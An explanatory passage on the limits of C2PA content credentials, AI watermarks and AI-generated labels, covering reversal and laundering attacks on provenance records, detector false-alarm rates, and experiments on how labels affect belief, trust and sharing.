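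The proposed check would need refining before a platform could use it. It looks for the source type that means a model generated the whole image, but C2PA has a separate type for pictures that AI only altered. It would also have to read the manifests of earlier versions, because when someone retouches an AI image by hand, the disclosure may appear only there. Without these changes, a platform could accuse people of hiding AI use that they had disclosed.

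### Reversal attacks and high-confidence results

In the laundering study, the manifest was misleading. A Microsoft report by Young and colleagues describes reversal attacks, which show that even a completely accurate record can mislead.

An attacker can make a genuine picture look synthetic by using AI on an unimportant part of it. For example, a mayor who denies the flood could have an AI program tidy a patch of sky in the photographer's picture. The program would correctly record that AI altered the image and add a watermark. If a platform reduced this to "Made with AI", many people would conclude that the flood never happened. Young and colleagues suggest showing the original picture and marking the region that changed, so that viewers can see the water was there from the start. SynthID Detector can highlight the parts of an image that carry the watermark, which may help in the same way.

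An attacker can also do the reverse, removing the marks from an AI-generated image of a flood and attaching a new manifest, signed with a stolen certificate, that falsely records it as a camera capture. A validator can reject the file once the certificate's owner has reported the theft and the validator's list of trusted signers is up to date. Until then the file will pass, as the Nikon forgeries did.

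Young and colleagues mainly propose showing the public only what they call high-confidence results. They considered 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks, and found only two ways to reach high confidence. In the first, the file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches. In the second, the manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file. They would let investigators see weaker signals, such as a fingerprint match, and want any tool that shows these to the public to distinguish them clearly from high-confidence results.

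Both routes require an exact match, so a picture that a platform has resized or recompressed will fail. The second route helps only when software has dropped the metadata but left the rest of the file intact. If applied strictly to the copies that people see on social media, the rule would therefore hide the watermark's result in the situation companies added the watermark to handle. A platform could avoid much of this problem by checking each file before processing it and keeping the result with the post, but that would not help with pictures saved from another platform.

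Google and OpenAI have not followed the proposal. Both will tell any member of the public that they found a watermark, even without a matching manifest. This is defensible if they claim nothing more, because a watermark can be good evidence that Google's AI made or edited at least part of an image, even if the copy has been resized. Microsoft is right to insist on a hash for the stronger claim that the image is the one Google's AI produced.

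### What to believe when the signals disagree

Many apparent disagreements between a manifest and a watermark detector occur because one signal is missing or incomplete. If a manifest records AI use but the detector finds no watermark, the generator may never have added one, or editing may have destroyed it. The viewer should normally believe the manifest, though the AI use it records may be a trivial edit. If a manifest records a few edits but not the picture's origin, and the detector finds an AI watermark, the watermark is the better guide. AI probably made or altered the picture before the editing program opened it.

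The manifest and the watermark truly conflict when a trusted manifest records that a camera captured the scene but a detector finds an AI watermark. Someone may have passed off a synthetic image as a photograph, edited a photograph with an AI tool that didn't record the change, or copied a watermark onto a genuine photograph. The detector may also be wrong.

The likelihood of each explanation depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose 100,000 pictures have trusted camera credentials. Fifty of them are laundered AI images with intact watermarks, and the rest are genuine and unmarked. At the 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate from Google's test, the detector would flag about 100 genuine pictures and all 50 laundered ones, so two-thirds of the contradictions would be false alarms. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would flag only about one genuine picture, and 98 per cent of the contradictions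 would be laundered images. A company that wants people to act on these contradictions should therefore publish the false-alarm rate of the detector it runs.

Without that figure, a viewer should treat the picture as unverified, rather than as real or fake. A journalist can also ask the photographer for the original file and check which part of the image carries the watermark. If the watermark covers only the sky, the journalist can ask how the picture was edited, but if it covers the whole scene, they should not publish the picture until the photographer has explained it. Platforms that run both checks could automatically withhold a "captured with a camera" label from any picture in which they find an AI watermark.

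## What labels do to belief, trust and sharing

Experiments only weakly support the argument's fourth premise, that viewers interpret what they see correctly, including when they see no provenance record. An "AI-generated" label makes people slightly less likely to believe a misleading post, but in the most careful test so far, the labels did not help people tell true claims from false ones. Detailed provenance panels can raise trust in genuine news pictures, though many readers misunderstand what the panels certify.

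### What a helpful label would do

Suppose someone posts a synthetic picture of a flood with the caption "the city centre this morning", and the platform labels it "AI-generated". A reader may not notice the label, or may misunderstand it, perhaps thinking that a fact-checker has rejected the post. Even if she understands it, she may still believe that the city centre flooded. And if she stops believing it, she may share the picture anyway because it looks dramatic. A label can work at one of these stages and fail at the next, so researchers who measure only belief learn little about sharing.

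A label's effect also depends on its wording. Process labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how someone made the content, while harm labels, such as "misleading", warn that it may deceive. A Content Credential can supply a process label automatically because the manifest records the type of source, but it can't supply a harm label because whether a picture misleads can depend on a caption that someone adds later. Evidence that harm labels work therefore doesn't show that credentials work. A credential can also supply a provenance panel, which lists details such as the photographer, the date and the edits.

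Lower belief is a poor measure of success on its own, because labels can make viewers more sceptical without making them better at telling accurate posts from misleading ones. Suppose viewers see 200 posts with AI-generated images, of which 100 make accurate claims and 100 make misleading ones. Without labels, they believe 60 of the accurate posts and 40 of the misleading ones. Labels lower belief by ten percentage points in both groups, to 50 and 30. Viewers now believe ten fewer misleading posts but also ten fewer accurate ones, so they still judge 120 of the 200 posts correctly.

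Psychologists measure this ability with a quantity called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of true claims people accept, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell true claims from false ones. In the example, labels barely change d′, from 0.51 to 0.52. If the labels had lowered belief only in the misleading posts, d′ would have risen to 0.78 and viewers would have judged 130 posts correctly.

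An equal fall in belief in true and misleading posts can still be useful if most of the labelled posts are misleading. If 180 of the 200 posts were misleading, the same labels would prevent 18 false beliefs and two true ones. If only 20 were misleading, the labels would prevent two false beliefs and 18 true ones. A fact-checker can choose to label only misleading posts, but a platform that labels every AI image also labels those that aren't misleading, and most AI content is not meant to deceive anyone.

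An equal fall in belief for true and false claims may also be the reasonable response to a process label. A reader who learns that a picture of a flooded street is synthetic loses the evidence that a photograph would have given her, so she should go back to what she would have believed from the caption alone. The label doesn't indicate whether the caption is true. An "AI-generated" label could therefore work exactly as its designers intended and still leave d′ unchanged.

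### Labels on AI-generated images

The most detailed evidence on label wording comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading, such as one that appeared to show Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The post had either no label or one of several small banners below the image. Participants reported how likely they were to share the post, did some unrelated tasks, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

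Every label lowered belief. In the first experiment, with 3,223 people, the "AI-Generated" label lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, although the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, a label that disclosed the image's AI origin and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

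Participants seem to have treated AI origin as evidence about whether content was true. In the second experiment, they rated the plain AI label more helpful than the plain "misleading" label for judging whether the content was true or false, although only the "misleading" label addressed that question.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any fall in belief counted as a success. Even a label that made people reject everything would have scored very well. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they tested only English-language posts in the United States, at a time when many people knew little about generative AI.

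Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, designed an experiment that could detect indiscriminate scepticism. They showed 1,354 people, half from the US and half from the EU, 24 posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, six of each combination. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last group saw incorrect labelling on a third of the posts. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about each post's central claim.

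| Post | How belief changed when the feed had labels | Better judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Fell | Yes |
| AI image, true claim | Fell | No |
| Human-made image, false claim | Rose | No |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear change | No difference |

The improvement was small. Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the images were labelled and 82.1 per cent when they were not. A rough calculation from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model suggests that belief in true claims with AI images fell by about five percentage points and belief in false claims with human-made images rose by about three.

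Overall, d′, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups that saw labels. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels made people worse at this, but much stronger evidence that labels did not make them noticeably better. d′ was about the same in the group whose labels were all correct as in the group that saw mistakes.

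Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim. Participants believed true claims less when they came with AI images, which may have been partly reasonable for the reason given above. They also believed false claims more when the images were human-made, which was not reasonable, because an image without an AI label can still be an old photograph with a false caption.

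Two features of the experiment could affect how well its results generalise. The researchers could not find enough real posts that used an AI image to illustrate a true claim, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. They also told participants to identify false claims, which probably made them more careful than people scrolling through a feed. Despite the results, three-quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms, though many of them did not trust the labels. Two-thirds of the participants who saw only correct labels thought that some AI images had gone unlabelled.

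Earlier work on text found a similar pattern. In experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work, with no journalist involved, not that the headline was false. This suggests that a more specific label, such as "AI adjusted the colours", might cause less unwarranted doubt. Altay and Gilardi caution that their results may not apply to images or to other countries. They cite research in which Americans said they would feel negatively about people who shared AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively.

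More recent experiments on political images have produced conflicting results on whether labels affect belief in claims. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labels made AI images seem less authentic and also lowered belief in the accompanying posts, even when their claims were true. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels reduced how much human involvement people saw in an image, but had no effect on whether they thought it was true. In both preprints, people understood the basic message about AI origin, but whether they then apply it to the claim may depend on how much the claim relies on the picture.

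The Debrief reported on an experiment with more than 400 people who read scientific information online. Disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. If other experiments find the same effect, even an accurate label about how content was made could make people worse at telling true information from false, though this experiment concerned written science and not pictures.

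### What people infer when a label is missing

Experiments can test whether a missing label changes what viewers believe, though how much it should do so depends on how common labels are. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports one such experiment, run in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, most about politics. Six had images that AI had generated or altered, and six had genuine news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two, three of the six AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

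Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the AI images by nearly the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. But the "Misleading" label came with a sentence explaining that the post contained AI-generated media, so participants in both groups learned that AI was involved. The experiment therefore did not test a label that warned that a post was misleading without mentioning AI.

Labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the size of the direct effect. Wittenberg and colleagues had suspected this implied authenticity effect but had not tested it. It was statistically significant for genuine photographs, where greater trust would be a benefit, but not for unlabelled AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to establish that the effect differed between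 the two kinds of image.

A small effect on unlabelled images can outweigh a larger effect on labelled ones if most images have no label. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091, and seeing labels raised it by 0.019 for images without one. Suppose these figures apply to misleading AI images on a platform that labels a share s of them. The average change in perceived authenticity is then

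−0.091s + 0.019(1 − s),

which is zero when s is about 17 per cent. If the platform labelled fewer than that, its labels would make misleading AI images more convincing on average. Instagram labelled 14 per cent of the AI posts in Indicator's March 2026 audit.

That does not show that Instagram's labels did harm. The experiment's estimate of the effect on unlabelled AI images alone is 0.011, though this is uncertain. If it is correct, the break-even share falls to about 11 per cent. People who see few labels may also infer less from a missing one, which would lower the break-even share further. Still, the calculation shows why partial labelling is risky even when the effect on each unlabelled image is tiny.

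Other studies disagree about whether labelling some content makes people trust unlabelled content more. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that partial labelling raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images, but note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover with headlines. *It Works When It Works* reports almost no overall effect, which it attributes to two opposing effects that nearly cancelled out. Seeing labels led people to infer that later, unlabelled AI images were authentic, but also made them more suspicious of images in general. If this explanation is right, either effect could be stronger on a real platform. Someone who has just seen several labelled fakes might become more suspicious of all images, while someone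 who assumes that the platform checks every post might become less suspicious of unlabelled ones.

Labelling genuine pictures might keep labels on synthetic ones from making people trust unlabelled images more. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, in which fact-checking warnings on some false headlines led readers to trust the headlines without warnings more. This side effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some headlines as verified, presumably because readers no longer took the lack of a warning as a sign of approval. But a "captured with a camera" label might also make people trust a genuine photograph with a false caption, and a platform would need far more credentials from cameras and phones than it now receives.

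### Provenance panels on news pictures

A provenance panel gives readers more information than a two-word label does. For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) built a mock social media feed with panels based on the C2PA standard. They asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate the images and videos in it, first without the panels and then with them. The panels mostly lowered trust in deceptive media, especially when they showed that an image combined several pictures. The fourth premise requires this kind of improvement in discrimination.

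But the panels also made some judgements of honest media less accurate. When a panel showed that the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, participants trusted the media less, and in some cases they disbelieved honest content. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. This is a serious problem because ordinary editing and expired certificates can leave honest pictures with broken records. Changing the design and terminology of the panels made no significant difference. Participants wanted quicker ways to judge credibility, but a detailed history takes careful reading.

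The largest experiment on C2PA panels tested only genuine news pictures. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran it in late 2024 and reported it in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026). They showed 6,114 people in the US, UK and Norway previews of news articles, each with a headline, short introduction and picture. In each country, the previews came from one outlet with high public trust and one with low trust, such as BBC News and The Sun in Britain. Below the picture, participants saw either no label, a Content Credentials logo, a panel with details such as the source and date, or a full panel that also covered verification and specific edits.

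The table gives the average change on seven-point scales, compared with no panel.

| Display | Clarity about the image's origin | Credibility of the images | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Source details | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full panel | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

A gain of half a point on a seven-point scale is worthwhile for a news organisation. The full panel produced the most trust in all three countries, while the logo alone had little effect and did not raise trust at all in the US. Platforms that reduce a credential to a small icon may therefore gain little trust, since hardly anyone opens the details behind one.

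The experiment shows that panels raise trust, but Trattner and colleagues showed participants no AI-generated or deceptive images, so they could not test whether panels raise trust only when the picture deserves it. The panels that raised trust in the outlets were also partly invented. Where information about a picture was missing, the researchers made up plausible details to keep the panels consistent, and they used standard placeholder text for the edits. Outlets that participants trusted less at the start gained slightly more trust. This could help an honest newspaper with a poor reputation, but an unreliable one might benefit just as much.

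Labels on pictures can also raise readers' trust in the text beside them. *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, by Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, reports a 2025 experiment with 202 people in the UK and US. It compared a C2PA label with two versions of a label that gave the picture's record a letter grade. None of the labels significantly raised trust in the images or changed which articles people chose, but all of them raised trust in the articles, even though they concerned only the pictures. When asked what the labels represented, 44 per cent of those who had seen one chose an answer about how trustworthy the article was.

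Only 4 per cent of participants looked for an explanation by clicking on the C2PA label or the question mark beside it, even though they were in a study and had no reason to hurry. The letter grades were easier to understand than the C2PA label, but they might make the misunderstanding worse, because an "A" beside a news story looks like a judgement on the story. Forstner and colleagues recommend putting a short explanation in the label itself.

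The BBC study that Trattner and colleagues cite, in which Content Credentials increased trust among 83 per cent of participants, is less encouraging than that figure suggests. Monday and Strappelli (2024), in *Does provenance build trust?*, report that the figure came from a "self-selecting, limited audience trial" in which 1,200 people answered three multiple-choice questions. People who choose to give feedback on a new feature are more likely than others to be interested in it, and asking them whether it increased their trust is less reliable than comparing them with a group that never saw it.

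The BBC's other research found that showing provenance had a mainly neutral effect on trust, with some signs of an increase. Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, in *Media Provenance* (2024), report that it increased trust in BBC News content among people who don't use the BBC. They also report that without provenance information, people trusted pictures from members of the public most, then stock images, then the news organisation's own editorial images, but with it they trusted all three equally.

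The BBC's neutral result and the gains reported by Trattner and colleagues may both be right. They acknowledge that their previews displayed the panels prominently, which probably strengthened the effect. On a real news site, readers may scroll past a panel or leave it closed.

### When viewers know that a video is fake

People may accept that a video is fake and still let it influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. They then rated whether he was guilty from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle.

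The second experiment is the most informative because it included both a deepfake and a genuine recording of an actor. Before the video, some participants saw a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, and gave an average rating of −0.29.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the genuine recording |
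|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63 per cent of the deepfake's influence. The video raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's without the warning, and 0.91 points with it. The small banners on images that Wittenberg and colleagues tested changed belief much less. One likely reason is that participants saw Clark and Lewandowsky's warning before the video and could hardly miss it. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) reports a Canadian experiment in which small labels similarly had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing, while labels covering the whole screen had the largest effect. Platforms might get better results by interrupting viewers, but they would be unlikely to do that for harmless content such as AI cartoons.

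More than a third of the deepfake's influence remained after the specific warning. That warning convinced far more people than the general one that the video was fake, but guilt ratings after the two warnings were almost the same. Clark and Lewandowsky also found that people who said they believed the warning still relied on what the fake official had said. Even a record of AI origin that was perfectly displayed and understood could therefore leave some of the damage in place.

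The percentages are rough because each group in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people. John Carter was fictional, and participants knew him only from a brief introduction and the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of a story to interpret rather than as evidence to discard, and Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out. The effect might be weaker for a real politician viewers already know a lot about.

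Some evidence suggests that deepfakes can influence even viewers who doubt them. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in the journal *Communication Research* in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Adding reasons to doubt the speaker may not make warnings more effective either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports an experiment that used a deepfake of a witness accusing someone of a crime.

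The right-hand column of the table shows that the guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29 when people were wrongly told that the genuine recording was a deepfake. A guilty official could therefore gain from a reversal attack, which aims to get genuine footage labelled as AI-generated. Even the general warning cast doubt on the genuine recording, so a platform that warns everyone about deepfakes without identifying any will make real evidence less convincing.

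Labels seem to have even less effect on written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans and found that labels did not make the messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label made such content seem less accurate and made readers less interested in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for it. This may be reasonable, because the quality of an argument for a tax doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a picture of a flood loses its value as evidence once the reader knows that a model made it.

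### From belief to sharing

In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief but did not significantly reduce people's stated willingness to share the post. The estimated falls in willingness to share were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the other three labels, "Artificial", "Manipulated" and "False", did reduce stated sharing. "AI-Generated" is the closest of the four to what a credential supports, and it did the least to discourage people from sharing a misleading image.

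Other survey experiments give mixed results on sharing and engagement. Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels made people less willing to share headlines, including true ones, and *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same for political posts. *It Works When It Works* reports no effect on intended engagement. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, it found that all ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much they engaged with it. A label that reduced sharing of both true and false posts would have the same weakness as one that reduced belief in both.

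All these experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they shared on a live platform, and none isolated what a Content Credential adds to an ordinary label. The effect on spread is therefore the least certain part of the evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues expect stated intentions to correlate with behaviour, but warn that effects may be smaller in a busy feed where people pay less attention to labels.

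Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts on a platform would not show whether labels affect sharing, because the posts also differ in other ways, including subject matter. Gamage and colleagues found that people engaged differently with political content and entertainment. If AI videos of talking animals spread widely and often carry labels, while fake war footage spreads less and rarely carries them, then labelled posts will be shared more, even if the labels discourage some people from sharing.

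The platform's decisions can distort the comparison further. Suppose an unlabelled post reaches 100,000 people and 1 per cent of them share it, for 1,000 shares. A label deters one in twenty of those sharers, which leaves 950. If the platform also recommends labelled posts half as often, the post reaches only 50,000 people and gets 475 shares. A researcher who saw only the totals might attribute the whole fall of 525 shares to viewers' reactions to the label, but those reactions account for only 50. The other 475 were lost because the platform recommended the post less often, which it could have done without showing anyone a label.

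The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Under Meta's new rules, when Instagram detects a realistic AI post without a label, it stops recommending the post until the creator adds one. Labelled posts could then reach more people than unlabelled ones for reasons unrelated to how viewers respond. Credentials might still reduce the spread of misleading posts by helping the platform decide what to recommend, whether or not viewers understand the labels.

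A Community Note on X usually disputes a claim or supplies missing context, which makes it closer to a "False" label than to "AI-generated". Users also choose which posts to correct, so notes appear on posts that somebody already considers misleading. Even if notes greatly reduce sharing, a neutral statement of origin might not. Warnings about misinformation don't always reduce engagement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of Twitter by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, which found that warning labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, though warnings that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction.

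A platform could get a much clearer answer by randomly assigning users to see the same AI posts with or without labels. It would keep its recommendations the same for both groups and count how often each group shared accurate and misleading posts. To isolate the value of provenance metadata, it could add a third group that saw the label and a panel showing information from the credential. The main ethical difficulty is that some users would see misleading posts without a warning, but many already do, because platforms miss so much AI content.

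Only the platforms can easily run such a test. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on the companies that build and distribute AI media to share more data on how labels affect audiences. Young and colleagues want C2PA or its members to lead research on how people use provenance displays and to publish the results. Google, Meta and TikTok are members and have the necessary data.

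## Which harms provenance can and cannot reach

Even a label that every viewer noticed and understood could prevent only harm caused by mistaken beliefs about where a picture or recording came from. The argument's fifth premise assumes that the harms at issue are of this kind. One way to test that assumption is to imagine that everyone who encounters a piece of media already knows its origin, and to ask how much harm would remain. Almost none would remain for a cloned voice begging for ransom money, but most would for a fake sexual image.

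| Harm | If everyone knew the origin | Where a record could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images of real people | Most of the harm would remain | When someone claims the image is real |
| Fraud by phone or video call | Almost all would disappear | Hardly anywhere, since the victim gets no file |
| Fraud with fake documents | Almost all would disappear | When a company checks the file |
| False images of news events and politicians | Much would disappear | When someone uploads or investigates the image |
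| Genuine images with false captions | Much would disappear if people also knew the date and place | When someone compares the record with the caption |
| Genuine recordings dismissed as fake | Much would disappear | When someone publishes a signed original |
| Disputed recordings in court | Part would disappear | When experts examine the original file |

### Sexual images and mockery

If a man uses an app to make a sexual image of a colleague and sends it round the office, saying that AI made it, the image humiliates her even though it deceives nobody. Recipients would learn nothing new from an "AI-generated" label, because he has already told them.

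Proof that an image is AI-generated matters more if somebody presents it as real, for example to blackmail the woman shown or get her dismissed from her job. The proof would refute the lie, though the image would still exist. A record that named the generator might also help the police identify which company to ask about the user. But the makers of "nudifiers", apps that produce fake nude images from ordinary photographs, have little reason to attach such a record. Nor are these apps obscure, since Indicator reported in April 2025 that Meta was still running advertisements for them.

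Measures that do not depend on what viewers believe suit this harm better. A generator can refuse to make the image, and a platform can block copies of it. Young and colleagues note that online services use hash matching to find images already known to be harmful or illegal. C2PA uses similar fingerprints to recover lost manifests, but a service can block an image it recognises without knowing the image's history.

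Mockery can also hurt people without deceiving anyone. In January 2026 Indicator wrote about synthetic videos of Renée Good that mocked her death, and called such videos "digital desecrations". A label confirming the video is fake does little for a grieving family. Ridicule may also partly explain the effect Petrova described, in which deepfakes damaged politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake.

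### Fraud by call and by file

Fraud with a cloned voice fits the fifth premise almost perfectly, since a mother who knew that software was imitating her son would not send money. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes phone scams in which the caller uses the cloned voice of a relative in distress to ask for urgent help. But provenance metadata can do almost nothing to prevent this fraud, because the mother hears a voice on the telephone and has no file to check, and the caller is pressing her to act at once.

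Her phone could in principle check for an invisible watermark, but it would find one only if the fraudster's software had added it. C2PA has covered live video since version 2.3, so a video-calling service might one day sign what a caller's camera records. Even then, a missing signature would be a useful warning only if her son's genuine calls were normally signed. For now she would do better to hang up and ring him on his usual number. Young and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI becomes able to imitate any individual's voice and face in real time.

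Provenance metadata can do more against fraud that involves a file. Young and colleagues cite an April 2025 report on how well OpenAI's image generator could produce fraudulent documents, such as fake receipts. When an employee emails a receipt to the accounts department, no social media platform has removed the metadata, and the company can check every receipt automatically. ChatGPT's images already had Content Credentials at the time, so a basic check could have caught a receipt that came straight from it. A more careful cheat would choose a generator that doesn't add them. Still, the check is easy to run and doesn't rely on ordinary viewers to notice or interpret a label.

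### False images of news events

A fake picture of a disaster or a candidate does much of its damage by making people believe that something happened. Here a credential or watermark is faster than human checking, because a platform can read the mark when somebody uploads the picture and label it before anyone else sees it.

Corrections by users take much longer. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) analysed about 152,000 pairs of X posts and Community Notes flagging an image or video as misleading. The median wait for a first note was 11.7 hours for posts with AI-generated images and 9.4 hours for posts with genuine images and misleading captions. Only about 31 per cent of the posts with AI images ever received a note that raters agreed was helpful, which X requires before it shows a note to viewers. AI images were 1.56 times as common among the most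 popular 1 per cent of posts as in the whole image sample, so a quick label could matter.

But even a quick label may do little for viewers who judge a recording by their politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to an X post containing an AI-generated recording about the conflict in Sudan. Beam Reports, a Sudanese outlet, had found in 2025 that the recording was fake. Of the comments, 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source, 15.1 per cent expressed support for the recording's subject, and only 10.3 per cent mentioned the use of AI.

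Most commenters distrusted the post, but mainly because it conflicted with their political views. Some believed the recording and rejected only the way the post presented it. A label could have given the sceptics a better reason for their distrust, and might have changed the minds of those who thought the recording was real. People who comment on such posts are probably more partisan than those who only read them, so the percentages may understate how much a label could help.

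### How much misleading media is made with AI

Most misleading images are not AI-generated, which limits what AI disclosure can achieve. *AMMeBa* (2024), a large survey of images in published fact-checks, found that AI images were extremely rare until 2023, then rapidly became nearly as common as conventional photo manipulation. Genuine images in a false context remained far more common. The data end in late 2023 and are now mainly of historical use.

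The posts that Chrysidis and colleagues analysed run from January 2021 to January 2026.

| How the media misled | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with a misleading caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

These are averages over five years, and the current share of AI images is probably higher. Chrysidis and colleagues counted about 1,500 AI images in 2023, 3,800 in 2024 and 5,500 in 2025. ImageWhisperer's smaller count, of 392 claims that 30 organisations had fact-checked over two weeks, also found fewer AI-generated images (53) than cases of genuine media in a false context (66). Another 45 claims involved old media passed off as new.

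The Community Notes figures are rough. They cover only posts that somebody had called misleading and that were still online when the researchers collected them, so an AI image that fooled everyone would be missing. According to Chrysidis's supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), a language model alone classified 73.7 per cent of the entries, and for posts with only a video it used only the text. The classifications agreed with the researchers' own in 87 to 95 per cent of a 600-item sample, so the broad ranking is probably right.

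AI images made up 16.3 per cent of the misleading images in the sample. If half of them carried a mark and platforms labelled half of those, labels would appear on about 4 per cent of all the misleading images (16.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 4.1). The figure would be about 6 per cent among the most popular posts, where AI images are more common. These marking and labelling rates are hypothetical, but even if both were 100 per cent, labels would appear on only 16.3 per cent of the misleading images in the sample.

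### Genuine images with false captions

If someone posts an old flood photograph with a new caption, an AI label can't expose the deception, but the capture date in the photograph's manifest might. The viewer is still mistaken about the photograph's origin, but only about when or where it was taken.

Few misleading pictures are likely to have a provenance record. No camera attached Content Credentials before October 2023, so older photographs have none unless somebody added them later. *AMMeBa* found that in most cases of false context, the misleading text was part of the image itself, as in a meme. Someone had therefore edited the picture, which may have removed its original record.

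Fact-checkers already have a good tool for these cases in reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture online. *AMMeBa* found that fact-checkers use it often, though they may be less likely to mention searches that failed. A capture record would help most with a photograph that has no earlier copy online, such as one taken last week in a different city.

An AI-generated image has no original for fact-checkers to find. *AMMeBa* reports that the share of manipulated images for which fact-checkers could show an unaltered original fell in 2023, as AI images became more common. An AI credential or watermark can instead show that a model made the image.

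### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Signed capture can help most clearly when somebody claims a genuine recording is a deepfake. Political scientists first tested how well such claims work in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks.

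In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story or video was fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other tried to rally supporters by accusing the politician's opponents. A control group saw no response. The table shows how much each version raised support for the politician, in standard deviations.

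| False claim | Written story, four experiments combined | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is hard to know what is true" | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw either false claim. But calling the story "fake news" was not clearly better than an ordinary denial. In the one experiment that compared them, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and could be due to chance.

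The politicians gained most when participants had no recording to watch. A credential can't help with a purely written report, and where a video existed, showing it was usually enough to defeat the claim. On this evidence, a signature would have added little in 2021. The second video result may be an early sign of change, though the researchers could not tell whether greater awareness of deepfakes, the recent elections or a different sample explained it.

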